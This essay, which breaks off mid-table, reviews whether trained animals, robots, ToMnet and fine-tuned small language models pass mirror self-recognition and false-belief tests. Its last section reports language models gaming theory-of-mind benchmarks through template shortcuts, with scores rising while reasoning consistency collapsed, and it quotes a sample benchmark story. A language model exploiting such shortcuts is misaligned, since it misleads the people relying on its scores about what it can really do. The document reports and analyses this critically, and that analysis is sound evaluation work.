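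In *Self-recognition in pigeons revisited*, Uchino and Watanabe (2014) trained two pigeons extensively in both skills, and both passed the mirror test. They considered it crucial that the two skills used the same movement, pecking, and earned the same food. Onur Güntürkün, a biopsychologist who has tested magpies with mirrors, told Nautilus that Uchino and Watanabe had done at least as well as Skinner's team.

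Two birds are enough to show that a pigeon can be trained to pass the mirror test, but the failures suggest that the training isn't as simple as Epstein had said. If the skills combine only when the trainer has matched the movement and the reward, the trainer is doing part of what a chimpanzee does for itself. Trainers can also mistakenly think that a pigeon is using the mirror. In a 2017 study at Ruhr University Bochum, pigeons seemed to find hidden food by its reflection but turned out to be seeing it at the edge of their wide field of vision. Peripheral vision can't explain a peck at a dot under a bib, but it could allow a bird to get through the earlier mirror training without learning what its trainers intended.

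### Building a behaviour to explain it

The mirror study was part of a larger programme that Epstein's group at Harvard named the Columban Simulation Project, after the pigeon's Latin name, *Columba livia*, and because "Columban" sounded like "computer". Researchers at a neighbouring school were using computer programs to simulate human behaviour, and Epstein's group meant to do the same with birds.

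The programme first targeted a 1978 report that two chimpanzees, Sherman and Austin, had used symbols to tell each other about hidden food. Epstein, Lanza and Skinner (1980), in *Symbolic Communication Between Two Pigeons*, taught two pigeons, Jack and Jill, to do something similar with colours. Jack pecked a key labelled "WHAT COLOR?" and Jill pushed her head through a curtain to see whether a hidden light was red, green or yellow. She then pecked the letter R, G or Y. Jack pecked "THANK YOU", which gave Jill food, and then pecked the key of the matching colour to get his own.

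The birds learned their parts separately over five weeks. After they had lived together for five days, both responded correctly on more than 90% of trials, compared with about 11% expected from guessing. When the researchers covered the letters, Jack's accuracy fell to 30%, roughly what he would get by choosing among three colours at random. So Jack had been relying on the letters, not on any gesture or sound.

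Epstein and colleagues called this "a sustained and natural conversation", but in their last paragraph they explained that Jack pecked the first key because doing so had reliably led to the steps that ended in food, and that Jill looked behind the curtain for the same reason. The researchers said that a similar account would fit the chimpanzees and comparable human language.

Sue Savage-Rumbaugh, who had led the chimpanzee work, objected that the resemblance was superficial. The chimpanzees did have more to name, 11 foods compared with the pigeons' three colours, and the pigeons, Jack and Jill, never exchanged roles in the original study. A simple explanation of the pigeons' behaviour may therefore not account for everything the chimpanzees did.

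Epstein claimed only that such simulations are "plausibility proofs", which show that a behaviour could have arisen in a certain way. They become more informative when researchers vary the training. In another study, his group gave 11 pigeons different training and then tested them on a version of a classic puzzle in which an animal must move a box under an out-of-reach banana. Three birds with the relevant experience solved it the first time they saw it. By comparing them with the others, the group could estimate what each kind of experience contributed.

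Epstein wrote that ELIZA, the program that imitated a psychiatrist, "testifies only to the finesse of the programmer", which is almost exactly what Gallup said about the pigeons. He defended the pigeon work by arguing that pigeons are organisms with a nervous system and an evolutionary past much closer to ours, and that his group was modelling how a behaviour is acquired as well as what it looks like. But the training helps explain the behaviour in children and chimpanzees only if they acquire it in a comparable way.

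### Monkeys that did more than they had learned

Chang and colleagues at the Chinese Academy of Sciences instead wanted to know whether rhesus monkeys fail the mirror test because they have no sense of their own bodies or because they can't connect what they see in a mirror with what they feel.

In a 2015 study, researchers sat monkeys in front of a mirror with their heads held still and shone a laser on their faces. The monkeys could feel the laser's heat and got food for touching the spot. After 12 to 38 days, they touched it about 95% of the time, and they continued to do so when the heat and food stopped. Live Science's *Can Monkeys Learn to Recognize Themselves in the Mirror?* reported that all seven monkeys learned to touch the spot, while Scientific American reported that five of the seven passed a mark test.

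The obvious objection was that the experimenters had rewarded the monkeys with food for touching marks on their faces, which is the response that counts as passing the test. Discover's *Monkeys Learn to Recognize Themselves in a Mirror* reported that when a trained monkey saw a companion with a mark, it touched the companion's mark and not its own face. The monkeys had therefore not simply learned to touch their faces whenever they saw a mark, but they had still been rewarded for the passing response.

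Chang, Zhang and colleagues (2017), in *Spontaneous expression of mirror self-recognition in monkeys after learning precise visual-proprioceptive association*, trained monkeys without putting marks on their faces. The monkeys learned to link what they saw in a mirror with proprioception, the sense of where one's limbs are, by touching a faint laser spot on a board beside them that they could see only in the mirror. After some weeks, the experimenters shone the same spot on the monkeys' faces for the first time, and all three trained monkeys touched it. They also passed the standard test with dye, in a chair and in their home cages.

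So far this resembles the pigeon experiment, with a board instead of a wall. But in their home cages, the monkeys also used the mirror to explore parts of their bodies they couldn't normally see, including their genitals, where nobody had put a mark. Untrained control monkeys did not do this. In a commentary on the study, Liu, Liu and Huang (2017) describe another comparison, in which a trained and an untrained monkey shared a cage divided by either glass or a mirror. Through the glass, the two interacted socially. When the experimenters switched to the mirror, only the trained monkey showed the touching response.

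Monkeys inspecting unmarked parts of their bodies is better evidence of self-recognition than any touch of a mark. As in the earlier odds calculation, training for a response raises the chance of a false pass. Nobody had trained the monkeys to examine their genitals, so a false pass should be much less likely with this behaviour. An animal that took the reflection for another monkey would also have little reason to examine itself this way.

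This evidence is not conclusive, though, because the monkeys had spent weeks earning food at a mirror, which might have made them more inclined to look into mirrors and fidget in front of them. A good control would be monkeys that earned as much food at a mirror without learning to locate anything by reflection. *Neural Evidence of Mirror Self-Recognition in the Secondary Somatosensory Cortex of Macaque* avoids part of this problem, but it covers only one animal. Researchers touched a Japanese macaque and moved its limbs while it sat in front of a mirror, and never rewarded it for touching itself. After two weeks, it reached for laser spots on its body and groomed places it could see only in the mirror.

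*Rhesus Monkeys (Macaca mulatta) Do Recognize Themselves in the Mirror* describes monkeys with surgical implants on their heads that failed the mark test but, without being trained to, used a mirror to groom the implants and look at their genitals. If these monkeys did recognize themselves, the mark test fails to detect self-recognition in some animals, and Chang's untrained controls are essential for knowing how much the training added.

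Pigeons have also shown untrained behaviour. After the Jack and Jill study, Epstein and Skinner taught each bird the other's role, removed the partition and left each bird alone with both keyboards. Within about 20 minutes a bird would look at the hidden colour, peck the matching letter, walk across, look back at the lit letter and then choose the colour. It didn't have to peck the letter to get food. The birds stopped pecking letters when the researchers removed the curtain, which left nothing to remember, and started again when the task became harder. They seemed to be using the letters as notes. Because this behaviour was untrained, it is good evidence that the birds had learned something more flexible than a fixed sequence of pecks, but it isn't evidence that they could hold a conversation. Untrained behaviour supports a claim about a capacity only if that capacity would predict it.

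### Whether training disqualifies a capacity

Gallup's supporters often treat any training as disqualifying. The primatologist Frans de Waal told Nautilus that "we can also train a bear to dance". Epstein and Koerner argued that children and chimpanzees have learned far more than the pigeons by the time they take the test, though without a teacher. Some of the best evidence for this comes from Gallup's own experiments, in which chimpanzees raised in isolation did much worse than chimpanzees born in the wild. After two of the isolated chimpanzees had lived together for three months, they showed signs of self-recognition in a retest, while a third that stayed alone did not.

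People have to learn about mirrors too. Epstein and Koerner mention a man blind from birth who gained his sight and had to keep reminding himself that a mirror was fastened to a wall, because he saw objects behind it. Adults may teach infants to recognise themselves by holding them up to mirrors and telling them who is there. *Multisensory integration and belief in the self* allows that humans may "be guided into" recognising themselves very early in life.

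So a learner trained to pass a test may still have the capacity the test is meant to measure. To judge whether it does, we can look at how much it can do that it wasn't taught. The article in Nautilus compared the pigeons to a student who gets a history exam in advance and memorises the order of the answers. A student who attended the lessons has also been trained, and we can tell the two apart by asking about something that wasn't on the exam. Children do well by this standard. Gallup and colleagues report that embarrassment and the use of personal pronouns appear only after children recognise themselves in mirrors, although they concede that such studies can rarely separate the effect of self-recognition from that of age. There is some evidence of this sort for Chang's monkeys and very little for the mirror-trained pigeons.

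The conclusion covers only trained animals. Neng Gong, a colleague of Chang's, told Live Science that the monkey's brain has the "hardware" for self-recognition but needs "software" from training. If so, the trained monkeys may recognise themselves while most monkeys do not. *Wild recognition* (2025) reports 135 laser-pointer tests on 51 untrained wild baboons. The baboons pawed at the laser spot when it was on their arms or legs but didn't touch their faces when they saw it there in the mirror, according to Science News' *Wild baboons don’t recognize themselves in a mirror*. Masanori Kohda, who studies the mark test in fish, cautioned that a laser spot doesn't move with the animal, so the baboons may not have seen it as a mark on their faces.

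## Robots and programs engineered for self-recognition and false-belief tests

The designers of a machine can list what they built in and what they left it to learn, so it should be easier to say how much of a pass is due to the machine's own learning than it was with the pigeons. The pigeons' trainers knew what they had rewarded but could only guess what the birds had learned.

### Nico's arm in the mirror

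Scassellati's group had worked on recognising a reflection by its motion for years before the press reports of 2012. *A Bayesian Robot That Distinguishes "Self" from "Other"* (Gold and Scassellati, 2007) describes a robot that learned for itself to match the motion it saw with its own, "without social understanding". *Learning About the Self and Others Through Contingency*, also by Gold and Scassellati, describes a related method that used the time delay between an action and the movement that follows it. Programs like these sort moving things into self and other, but they don't work out where a reflected hand is in space. Justin Hart took up that problem.

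Nico first learned, by watching its arm move, how the positions of its joints correspond to where its hand appears in its cameras. It then viewed the hand in a mirror in several poses. Because it already had the hand's actual position in each pose, it could calculate the viewpoint from which the hand would look as it did in the mirror. That viewpoint works like a second camera behind the glass, and the robot could use it to convert a reflection into a position in space.

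Hart and Scassellati checked these positions against the robot's own model of its arm. The two differed by an average of 31.55 mm when Nico used the mirror and 5.12 mm when it saw the hand directly. Predictions of where the hand would appear in the camera image were off by about 18 pixels with the mirror and 6 without. io9 complained that the robot located its arm "very poorly", to within two centimetres, and the paper's figure for the mirror is worse. But locating its hand to the nearest millimetre would not make the robot any more self-aware.

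This was not the mark test because Nico had nothing to discover about itself. Nobody had altered its appearance, and it didn't have to work out whose hand it was looking at because, according to Science Illustrated, it recognised the hand by an attached visual token.

Hart planned to go further. He told Yale Daily News that Nico would learn a three-dimensional model of its body and colouring, and that he would then change something about its appearance and have the robot find the difference in a reflection. Ambarish Goswami, a scientist at Honda's research institute, told the same newspaper that this kind of self-awareness was "purely an image-processing program".

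There appears to be no published report that Nico ever took the test. *Robot in the mirror* (Hoffmann, Wang and colleagues, 2020), a review of mirror robots, cites Hart's 2014 thesis for its computer vision and geometry without mentioning a mark test. Lanillos, Pages and Cheng (2020) wrote in *Robot self/other distinction* that robots still could not pass the original test. So no known pass supports the attribution claim about Nico. The feasibility claim is sound but modest: a robot that has learned how its arm moves can use a mirror to locate its hand to within about three centimetres.

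### Recognition by matching movement

Junichi Takeno, a roboticist at Meiji University in Japan, claimed success well before Nico became famous. In *The Self-Aware Robot* (2006), he presented "the world's first successful result of mirror image cognition" and counted more than 26,000 websites that picked up the story within a couple of weeks of a Discovery Channel item.

*A Robot Succeeds in 100% Mirror Image Cognition* (Takeno, 2008) reports three experiments with a Khepera II, a small commercial robot. Its program copied the movements of whatever was in front of it, calculated how often the two matched, and lit a blue lamp at each match. The robot's movements matched those of its reflection in a mirror about 70% of the time. The rate was about 60% with a second robot that the first controlled through cables, and about 50% with an independent robot running the same program.

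Takeno reasoned that because the cabled robot moved on command, it was part of the first robot's body, like a hand or foot. He therefore counted anything that matched at least as well as the cabled robot, 60% or more, as the self. The reflection always scored higher than the cabled robot, so recognition was "100%" in this sense. Conscious Robots' *Can a robot pass the mirror test?* (2010) describes the result as passing with 70% accuracy and expresses reluctance to call the robots self-conscious.

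Takeno's own explanation of the figures shows the problem with the attribution claim. The partners differed in friction with the floor, in small variations between motors and sensors, and in the complexity of their programs. The matching rate therefore measures how closely something copies the robot. Takeno asked whether the robot could tell itself from any other robot and answered, "No, it can't", since it would mistake a sufficiently capable partner for part of itself. Takeno saw this as a promising clue to how people come to accept artificial limbs.

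Takeno called the program a "conscious system", on the theory that consciousness originates in the consistency of cognition and behaviour. McDermott's advice about names is useful here. One of the program's three small networks copied the partner. Another, "a simple feelings system", made the robot back away when the partner was too close and advance when it was far off. The third coordinated them. Described by what its networks did, the machine shows only that a small robot can tell its reflection from an independent twin by how well the other's movements match its own.

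Lanillos and colleagues built a more capable version of the same idea. Their robot, TIAGo, has a wheeled base and a single arm, which it waved left and right at irregular intervals in front of a mirror. At first it couldn't predict where the reflected hand would appear. After about ten seconds of practice, a neural network had learned to predict the hand's position in the image from the angles of the arm's joints. The robot then kept a running score, updated at every moment:

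score ← score + ln P(observed position | predicted position) + ln P(motion came from own action)

The logarithm of a probability is close to zero when the probability is near one and falls steeply as the probability approaches zero. A surprising movement therefore counts heavily against self-recognition, and the robot identifies what it sees as itself only after a long run of accurate predictions.

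The robot recognised itself in all 100 trials, ten at each of ten random positions in front of the mirror. When it faced a similar robot making the same movements with different delays, it correctly classified it as another robot. It also distinguished itself from a person who tried to copy its movements. If the other's movements were perfectly synchronised with its own, however, it would mistake the other for itself. Lanillos and colleagues pointed out that people also feel in control of an arm that moves exactly as they intend, so this error alone doesn't distinguish the robot from humans.

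Before the robot saw a mirror, its designers had trained a second network to recognise the visual motion that the robot's arm movements produce. They also wrote the rule that accurate prediction means "self", and the vision system could follow only one moving object. The robot itself learned only how its arm looked in this particular mirror from wherever it was standing.

Lanillos and colleagues agreed that it was debatable whether robots recognise themselves as chimpanzees do. They quoted a complaint by James Anderson and Gallup that programming a machine to simulate features of self-recognition doesn't show that the underlying mechanisms are "even remotely related", and claimed only common ground at the level of sensation and movement. TIAGo is very good at noticing the matching movement, the first of the two parts of self-recognition that Wittek's group distinguished in the pigeon study.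 Its output, "it is me", is a label its programmers attached to a high score, and the robot does nothing further with it.

### Touching the mark

TIAGo's test did not include a mark, but Hoffmann and colleagues studied how a robot could detect one, using a small humanoid called NAO. They divided the mirror test into three steps: identifying the reflection as oneself, noticing something new on the face, and reaching for it. They modelled only the second step in detail.

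For that step, a neural network learned from 800 mirror images what the robot's face looks like at different head angles. To find a mark, the program compared the camera image *I* with the predicted image *Î*, pixel by pixel:

novelty = (|*I* − *Î*| − μ) / σ²

Here μ is the average prediction error at that pixel and σ² is how much the error normally varies. Eyes and reflections are hard to predict even on an unmarked face, and dividing by σ² stops the program from treating them as marks. Without this correction, many parts of the face stood out and the program couldn't isolate the mark.

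The researchers engineered the robot's reaching by manually moving its arm and head until the arm was close to a mark, recording the joint angles, and repeating this for marks in different places. A small network then learned to convert a mark's position in the image into five joint angles. Using this network, the robot reached for sticky notes of various colours and sizes on its face. A second NAO, which looked quite different, did the same after retraining.

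This is the closest any of these machines came to Gallup's criterion. Unlike the work with Nico, it supports the claim that a robot can find an unfamiliar mark on its reflected face and move its hand there. But Hoffmann and colleagues assumed the first step, self-identification. They also argue that an animal shouldn't pass if it mistakes its reflection for a marked companion and then checks its own forehead. Their robot would presumably fail that control, because its program doesn't check whose face is in the image. If a marked twin stood where the reflection should be, the robot would move its hand to its own face. Chang's trained monkeys, when shown a marked companion, touched the companion.

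Someone could combine the two systems, and Hoffmann's group cited Lanillos's work as a source for the missing step. The combined system would be a much better candidate, but it would still touch the mark only because its designers programmed it to. Hoffmann's group insists that responses should be spontaneous, because a subject trained by reward may learn to touch the mark without going through the two earlier steps.

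The Hoffmann group's robot may be more useful for understanding the mirror test than for passing it. Building each step showed how little anyone knows about how infants and animals perform it. The group suggested recording where subjects look, whether they reach for the wrong side of the face, and whether they use touch to correct a bad first attempt. They also proposed using distorting mirrors to test whether the reflection guides the hand.

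### A mirror test for an image network

A group led by Azadeh Alavi at RMIT University in Melbourne adapted the mirror test to convolutional neural networks, a standard kind of image-recognition program with no body. Such a network turns an image into a list of numbers, called features, which it uses to classify the image. *Analyzing Advanced AI Systems Against Definitions of Life and Consciousness* (Alavi, Akhoundi and Kouchmeshki, 2025) reports that partly trained networks could distinguish their "self" features from "foreign" ones with complete accuracy.

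The researchers here changed the test to suit the network, rather than designing a machine for the original test as Hart and Hoffmann had. Their version keeps only the requirement to tell self from other, and even that has changed its meaning. Gallup's chimpanzees used a reflection to learn something new about their own bodies and then acted on it. The network only sorts features into two groups, with no mark, no movement and nothing to find out about itself. Two networks can leave different statistical traces in their features, so a third program could learn to do the same sorting without being either of them. The result would count as self-recognition only if it depended on the network's relation to its own features.

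Alavi and colleagues say the result doesn't confirm subjective experience, but they call it an example of "a rudimentary self-model". Even that description is too strong. Perfect accuracy shows that the two groups of features are separable. A self-model would also let the network predict or correct something about itself, which the sorting task doesn't require.

### A proof of not having taken a pill

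Selmer Bringsjord's laboratory at Rensselaer Polytechnic Institute deliberately builds machines to pass tests, an approach it calls Psychometric AI. In *Real Robots that Pass Human Tests of Self-Consciousness*, Bringsjord, Licato and colleagues list the hand-written statements they gave a simulated robot called Cogito for the mirror test: if another agent twice performs the same actions as I do, it is my mirror reflection; if my reflection has a red splotch on its head, so do I; wiping my forehead removes the splotch; and I don't want the splotch. A program can deduce from these statements that it should wipe its forehead, but the people who wrote them had already solved the test.

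The paper's main demonstration, in 2015, used three NAO robots and a puzzle that the philosopher Luciano Floridi had proposed as a harder test of self-consciousness. In the puzzle, each robot receives either a placebo or a "dumbing pill" that makes it unable to speak, and the experimenter then asks which pill it received. The researchers secretly muted two of the robots, then tapped all three on the head instead of giving them pills.

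Each robot ran a theorem prover, a program that searches for logical proofs, and tried to prove that it hadn't taken the dumbing pill. All three failed for lack of information and tried to say "I don't know", but only one made a sound. It heard itself, added this fact to its knowledge and tried again. This time it could prove that it hadn't taken the pill, because a robot that takes one cannot speak afterwards and it had just spoken. The robot apologised and announced that it now knew.

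The designers had supplied the rule about pills and speech, the two possibilities, and the forms of inference, including one chosen to make this proof easier. In an earlier version, set in a simulated world, the robot could not perceive its own voice, so the designers' program also inserted the crucial observation that the robot had said "I don't know". A person had to type the question a second time to start the second proof.

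Engadget's *Cute Nao robot exhibits a moment of self-awareness* (2015) concluded that the robot "was self-aware at that particular point in time". In the paper's disclaimer section, Bringsjord had already said that he doesn't believe any of the robots are self-conscious and thinks no mere machine could be, because that would require real subjective experience. He claimed that the robots had some of the logical structure of self-consciousness. Gizmodo suspected that people overrated the robots because they were cute and made human-like gestures.

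One can doubt the attribution claim without sharing Bringsjord's view of machines. REINS's *Did three Nao robots pass a test for artificial consciousness?* (2015), a post by a research project at Utrecht University, called the news reports "a gross exaggeration". It objected that the puzzle requires a robot only to remember what it has said. A tape recorder with a theorem prover attached would have what the puzzle demands. Observing oneself is probably necessary for self-consciousness, but it isn't sufficient, and remembering one's own words is not an especially relevant kind of self-observation.

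The feasibility claim still holds, since a physical robot did hear its own voice and draw the right conclusion. The theorem prover could also solve puzzles beyond the one in the demonstration if somebody wrote out their premises in its logical language. The philosopher John Sullins, quoted in The Independent's *A robot has passed a self-awareness test*, described the method as finding an interesting philosophical problem and then engineering a robot to solve it. He meant this as praise, but it also implies that most of the intelligence came from the people who chose the problem and engineered the robot.

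### ToMnet and the swapped objects

The most substantial system in this group, ToMnet (named after "theory of mind"), addressed false belief. Rabinowitz, Perbet and colleagues, mainly at DeepMind, presented it in *Machine Theory of Mind* (2018). They wanted a system that would learn how others behave by watching them. Earlier programs had mostly relied on handwritten models that treated an agent as a planner pursuing a goal.

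ToMnet observes simple artificial agents moving around an 11-by-11 grid with walls and coloured objects in random places. An agent can move up, down, left or right, or stay put. Some agents in the experiments moved at random, and some calculated the best route. Others were neural networks that had learned by trial and error and could see only part of the grid. ToMnet sees the whole grid but has no access to an agent's goals, rewards or program.

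It consists of three neural networks, which the researchers trained together:

*e*<sub>char</sub> = Σ *f*(past episode)

*e*<sub>mental</sub> = *g*(current episode so far, *e*<sub>char</sub>)

prediction = *h*(current grid, *e*<sub>char</sub>, *e*<sub>mental</sub>)

The character network, *f*, turns each past episode of an agent's behaviour into a list of numbers and adds the lists together. The total, *e*<sub>char</sub>, summarises the agent's character, such as which object it prefers. The mental-state network, *g*, summarises what the agent has done so far in the current episode. The prediction network, *h*, uses both summaries to predict the agent's next step, which object it will eventually take and which cells it is likely to visit. ToMnet is trained on many agents, so it learns to characterise a new one quickly.

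ToMnet also worked on agents that weren't in its training data. In one experiment, the researchers trained it on 120 agents and tested it on another 120. Some of the agents could see nearby cells but had no memory, and ToMnet's summaries of them fell into two clusters that the researchers hadn't known about. Agents in one cluster followed walls on the left, and those in the other followed walls on the right.

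To create false beliefs, the researchers required each agent to visit a star before collecting its favourite object. Whenever the agent stepped on the star, there was a 10% chance that the four objects other than the star would instantly change places. An agent with a five-by-five-cell view centred on itself noticed the swap only if it happened within two cells. Otherwise it headed for where it had last seen its favourite, as Sally goes to her basket.

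For the grid version of the Sally-Anne test, the researchers steered an agent past its favourite blue object and on to the star. The agent would then normally turn back to the left. They measured how much a swap reduced the probability of doing so:

reduction = [P(left | no swap) − P(left | swap)] / P(left | no swap)

The agents themselves showed a large reduction when the swap took place in their view and none when it didn't. ToMnet predicted the same pattern, even though it saw every swap. An observer that confused its own knowledge with the agent's would have predicted a large reduction in both cases, like a child who says that Sally will look in the box.

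Because this scenario was hand-made, Rabinowitz's group also tested swaps in ordinary random grids. ToMnet again predicted that agents would respond more to nearby changes than to distant ones, but its predictions changed less sharply at the edge of an agent's view than they should have, and it predicted some response to swaps the agent couldn't have seen. It also predicted that agents would eventually correct their course after an unseen swap. When agents differed in how far they could see, it inferred each one's range from past behaviour. Most surprisingly, the results were much the same when ToMnet's training included no swaps. This shows transfer within one small world, which none of the mirror robots matched.

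Rabinowitz and colleagues concluded that ToMnet had implicitly learned that agents act on their own view of the world, even when it is mistaken. ToMnet might instead have learned a simpler rule that doesn't involve beliefs, which is that changes an agent can't see don't affect its next step. In the grid, tracking a belief could involve little more than this rule, because agents learn about objects only by being near enough to see them. Separating the two explanations would require an agent that gets information in some other way. For example, if somebody tells Sally that the marble is now in the box, she will look there even though she never saw it move. Agents in the grid can't be told anything, and each is alone, so no other agent plays Anne's part.

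So the attribution claim holds for the narrow capacity to predict where an agent will go after missing a change, but it is unsupported for theory of mind as psychologists use the term. ToMnet couldn't have followed Baron-Cohen's puppet story or answered a question about it. Its developers acknowledged that they had worked only in grids, had always given the observer a complete view, and had not put ToMnet inside an agent that had to act on its predictions. They left the question of whether it could tell friendly agents from hostile ones for later work.

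In a further version, the researchers made beliefs explicit by training the agents to report where they thought each object was, and training ToMnet to predict those reports from the agents' movements. It succeeded, but Rabinowitz's group expected the method to fail outside the grid, because people rarely give observers a continuous record of their beliefs to learn from, and nobody could predict another person's beliefs about everything.

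A neural network can learn to predict how an agent with a false belief will behave from observation alone, without any hand-coded psychology. This is a stronger claim about feasibility than any of the robots support.

### What later general models took from these machines

General-purpose models contain very little of this engineering. A large language model has no geometric model of an arm, no rule that accurate prediction of movement means "self", no list of axioms about mirrors and splotches, and no separate networks for character and mental state. Like the learned parts of TIAGo, Hoffmann's NAO and ToMnet, it was trained by reducing the errors in a neural network's predictions, but they resemble each other in this way because they all use a much older technique. The success of Nico or Takeno's robot is therefore no reason to expect self-awareness in a chatbot.

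ToMnet is a partial exception. "Machine Theory of Mind", the paper that introduced it, credits its success not to any special feature of the design, which it calls "very straightforward", but to an ability that can arise simply from observing competent agents. If that is right, the three networks matter less than the training task, and a language model has a related task, predicting text, much of which is about people who are mistaken about something. This gives the forecast claim some support that the mirror robots can't provide. It is far from a demonstration, since ToMnet saw the true state of its world and every action of the agents it watched, while a writer may leave out both what is true and what the characters have seen.

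## Experiments that train language models on theory-of-mind tests

ToMnet was trained to model false beliefs from the behaviour of agents on a grid, and it could do nothing else. Since 2025, several groups have instead trained small general-purpose language models on published theory-of-mind tests, most of which derive from the Sally-Anne story. Researchers can measure how far any improvement carries over to other tests by scoring the same model before and after training, both on the test used in training and on tests that were left out.

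### Rewarding correct answers

Most of these experiments use reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards, which had already made language models better at mathematics. The model reads a story and a question and writes several attempts, often eight, each consisting of some reasoning and a final answer. A simple program checks each final answer, giving, say, one point if it is right and none if it is wrong. It then compares each attempt with the average:

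advantage = (reward − average reward) / standard deviation of the rewards

If two of eight attempts are right, the average reward is 0.25, so the right attempts score 0.75 above average and the wrong ones 0.25 below it. Training changes the model's parameters to make the right attempts more likely and the wrong ones less likely, then repeats the process with new questions.

The program doesn't check whether the reasoning makes sense, so the model gets the same reward for reaching the right answer through confused reasoning or a trick as it does for working out what each character believes. Most of the groups also tried supervised fine-tuning, in which the model learns to give the correct answer directly, without writing any reasoning.

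### Practice that did not carry over

In *Small LLMs Do Not Learn a Generalizable Theory of Mind*, Sarangi and Salam (2025) applied reinforcement learning to Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, a model with seven billion parameters. They took 900 training questions from each of three datasets. HiToM has template-generated stories in which people move an object and leave the room. FANToM has conversations that people join and leave, so some miss part of what the others say. ExploreToM has false-belief stories that a search program selected because they are hard for language models.

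Sarangi and Salam trained seven models, one for each combination of the three datasets, and tested them on 12 tasks. They used a fourth dataset, OpenToM, only for testing.

Training worked very well on the practised material. The model trained only on FANToM scored 91.5% on that test's false-belief questions, compared with 27% for the untrained model when told to reason step by step. Guessing on a two-choice question would score 50% on average, well above 27%, so the untrained model evidently tended to choose the wrong answers. Part of the gain may have come from reversing that tendency.

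On OpenToM, the seven trained models scored between 56.9% and 61.8%, and the untrained model scored 59.2%. With about 600 questions, differences of two or three points could easily be due to chance. The FANToM model also did no better than the untrained model on a new kind of question about the same sort of conversation, scoring 40.9% against 43% when it had to list all the characters who knew a fact or could answer a question. Lists are harder because one wrong name can make the whole answer wrong, but a model that had learned to track who knows what should have improved at least a little.

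The strangest results came from HiToM, whose questions have different orders. A first-order question asks where Anne thinks the object is, a second-order question asks where Sally thinks Anne thinks it is, and so on up to the fourth order. People and untrained models generally find higher orders harder. Sarangi and Salam trained models on different orders and measured their accuracy on each:

| Training | First order | Second order | Third order | Fourth order |
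|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 65.8% | 48.3% | 29.2% | 34.2% |
| First order only | 75.0% | 56.7% | 38.3% | 27.5% |
| Fourth order only | 35.0% | 52.5% | 73.3% | 85.8% |
| First to third order | 73.3% | 77.5% | 86.7% | 94.2% |

The model trained on the first three orders did best on fourth-order questions, which its training had not included. Training only on fourth-order questions nearly halved accuracy on the easiest ones. Sarangi and Salam concluded that the models were exploiting patterns in the templates, but didn't identify the patterns.

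### Rules that give the right answers

Zhong, Lai and colleagues (2026), in *From Shortcuts to Reasoning*, looked for such patterns in eight theory-of-mind datasets. They showed a language model a sample of questions and answers from each dataset and asked it to suggest shortcuts. They then turned each suggestion into a small program, *h*, and ran it on other questions from the same dataset. They flagged the dataset if

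*A*(*h*) − max(1/*K*, *A*<sub>majority</sub>) ≥ 0.2

where *A*(*h*) is the proportion of questions the program gets right, *K* is the number of possible answers and *A*<sub>majority</sub> is the score for always giving the commonest answer. On a balanced two-choice test, a rule therefore has to reach 70%. With 15 options, as in HiToM, about 27% is enough. The result also had to be statistically significant. A separate check measured how much superficial features, such as the length of an option, revealed about the right answer.

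The audit by Zhong and colleagues flagged HiToM, FANToM, ExploreToM and the older dataset ToMi. It cleared OpenToM, the conversation dataset ToMATO, and two datasets that combine video and text, MMToM and MuMA-ToM. The audit therefore flagged all three of Sarangi and Salam's training sets but cleared their main test set.

The flag on ExploreToM is more damaging than the one on ToMi. In ExploreToM, questions about rooms make up 58% of the data, and naming the only or most prominent room in the story answers 98% of them correctly. In ToMi, two rules score 75% overall: naming the last container in the story if the question asks where the object is "really" or "now", and naming the first if it asks about the beginning. But these are the control questions from the Sally-Anne test, and naming the last container is the correct way to answer where the object is now. The rules show that ToMi's overall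 score is weak evidence of reasoning about beliefs, but not that its belief questions have a shortcut.

According to Zhong and colleagues, answering with the object's location when the "outermost" character left is correct for 95% of HiToM questions overall and 99% of third- and fourth-order ones. The following story from *HI-TOM* (He, Wu and colleagues, 2023), the paper that introduced the dataset, shows how this works. The remarks that the characters make at the end are omitted.

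Emma, Charlotte, Benjamin, Aiden and Isabella enter a workshop, where a pear is in a red treasure chest. Emma moves the pear to a blue suitcase and leaves. Charlotte leaves, then Benjamin. Aiden moves the pear to a blue crate and leaves. Isabella moves the pear back to the treasure chest and leaves. Where does Benjamin think Aiden thinks Isabella thinks the pear is?

If the outermost character is the first one named in the question, only Benjamin matters for the rule. The pear was in the blue suitcase when he left, so the answer is the blue suitcase.

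Tracking beliefs takes longer. Isabella believes the pear is in the treasure chest because she put it there. Aiden left before she moved it, so he thinks she believes it is still in the crate. Benjamin left before Aiden touched the pear, so he thinks it is still in the suitcase and has no reason to think that Aiden would expect Isabella to believe anything else. The answer is again the blue suitcase.

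The two methods can give different answers. Suppose the question is where Isabella thinks Benjamin thinks the pear is. The pear was in the treasure chest when Isabella left, so the rule gives the treasure chest. But Isabella saw Benjamin leave while the pear was in the suitcase, so the right answer is the suitcase.

Zhong and colleagues don't define "outermost". If it means the character named first, the rule is hard to reconcile with their 99%. Because He and colleagues chose the characters in each question at random, the first one named should often leave after one of the others, and the rule would then often fail. It does much better if "outermost" means whichever named character leaves first. In a story like this one, where people leave one at a time and never come back or talk, that version is always right, because a nested belief can include only the moves that every named character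 saw. The rule is then more a summary of what tracking beliefs involves in a very simple world than a trick. But it still lets a model answer a fourth-order question by looking up a single departure, without representing anyone's view of anyone else's view.

The design of the questions may also explain why accuracy rose with difficulty. A cruder rule would be to always give the object's location when the first of the five characters left. This rule is right whenever the question names that character, which happens 20% of the time when the question names one character, 40% with two, 60% with three and 80% with four. It is also right by chance when nobody has moved the object in the meantime. Sarangi and Salam's model trained only on fourth-order questions scored roughly what this rule would on these four types of question: 35.0%, 52.5%, 73.3% and 85.8%. Longer stories and conversations between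 characters complicate the calculation, and neither team tested for the rule. The model trained on the first three orders must have learned something more, since it got 73.3% of first-order questions right.

### Training on cleaner data

To see how flawed data affects a model, Zhong and colleagues used reinforcement learning to train the same seven-billion-parameter Qwen model on ExploreToM. The model's score on ExploreToM rose from 62.0% to 94.3%, but its score on HiToM fell from 43.6% to 35.3%. Other language models rated the logical consistency of its reasoning on ExploreToM at 4.5 out of 10 before training and 1.0 after.

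They then trained models on the datasets that had passed the audit. The table shows accuracy on OpenToM and ToMATO, including versions whose stories they had rewritten to change the correct answer, and on datasets not used in training.

| Trained on | Tested on | Untrained | Supervised fine-tuning | Reinforcement learning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenToM | OpenToM | 46.4% | 83.1% | 89.1% |
| OpenToM | OpenToM, rewritten | 46.0% | 66.0% | 81.2% |
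| ToMATO | ToMATO | 67.5% | 87.9% | 90.0% |
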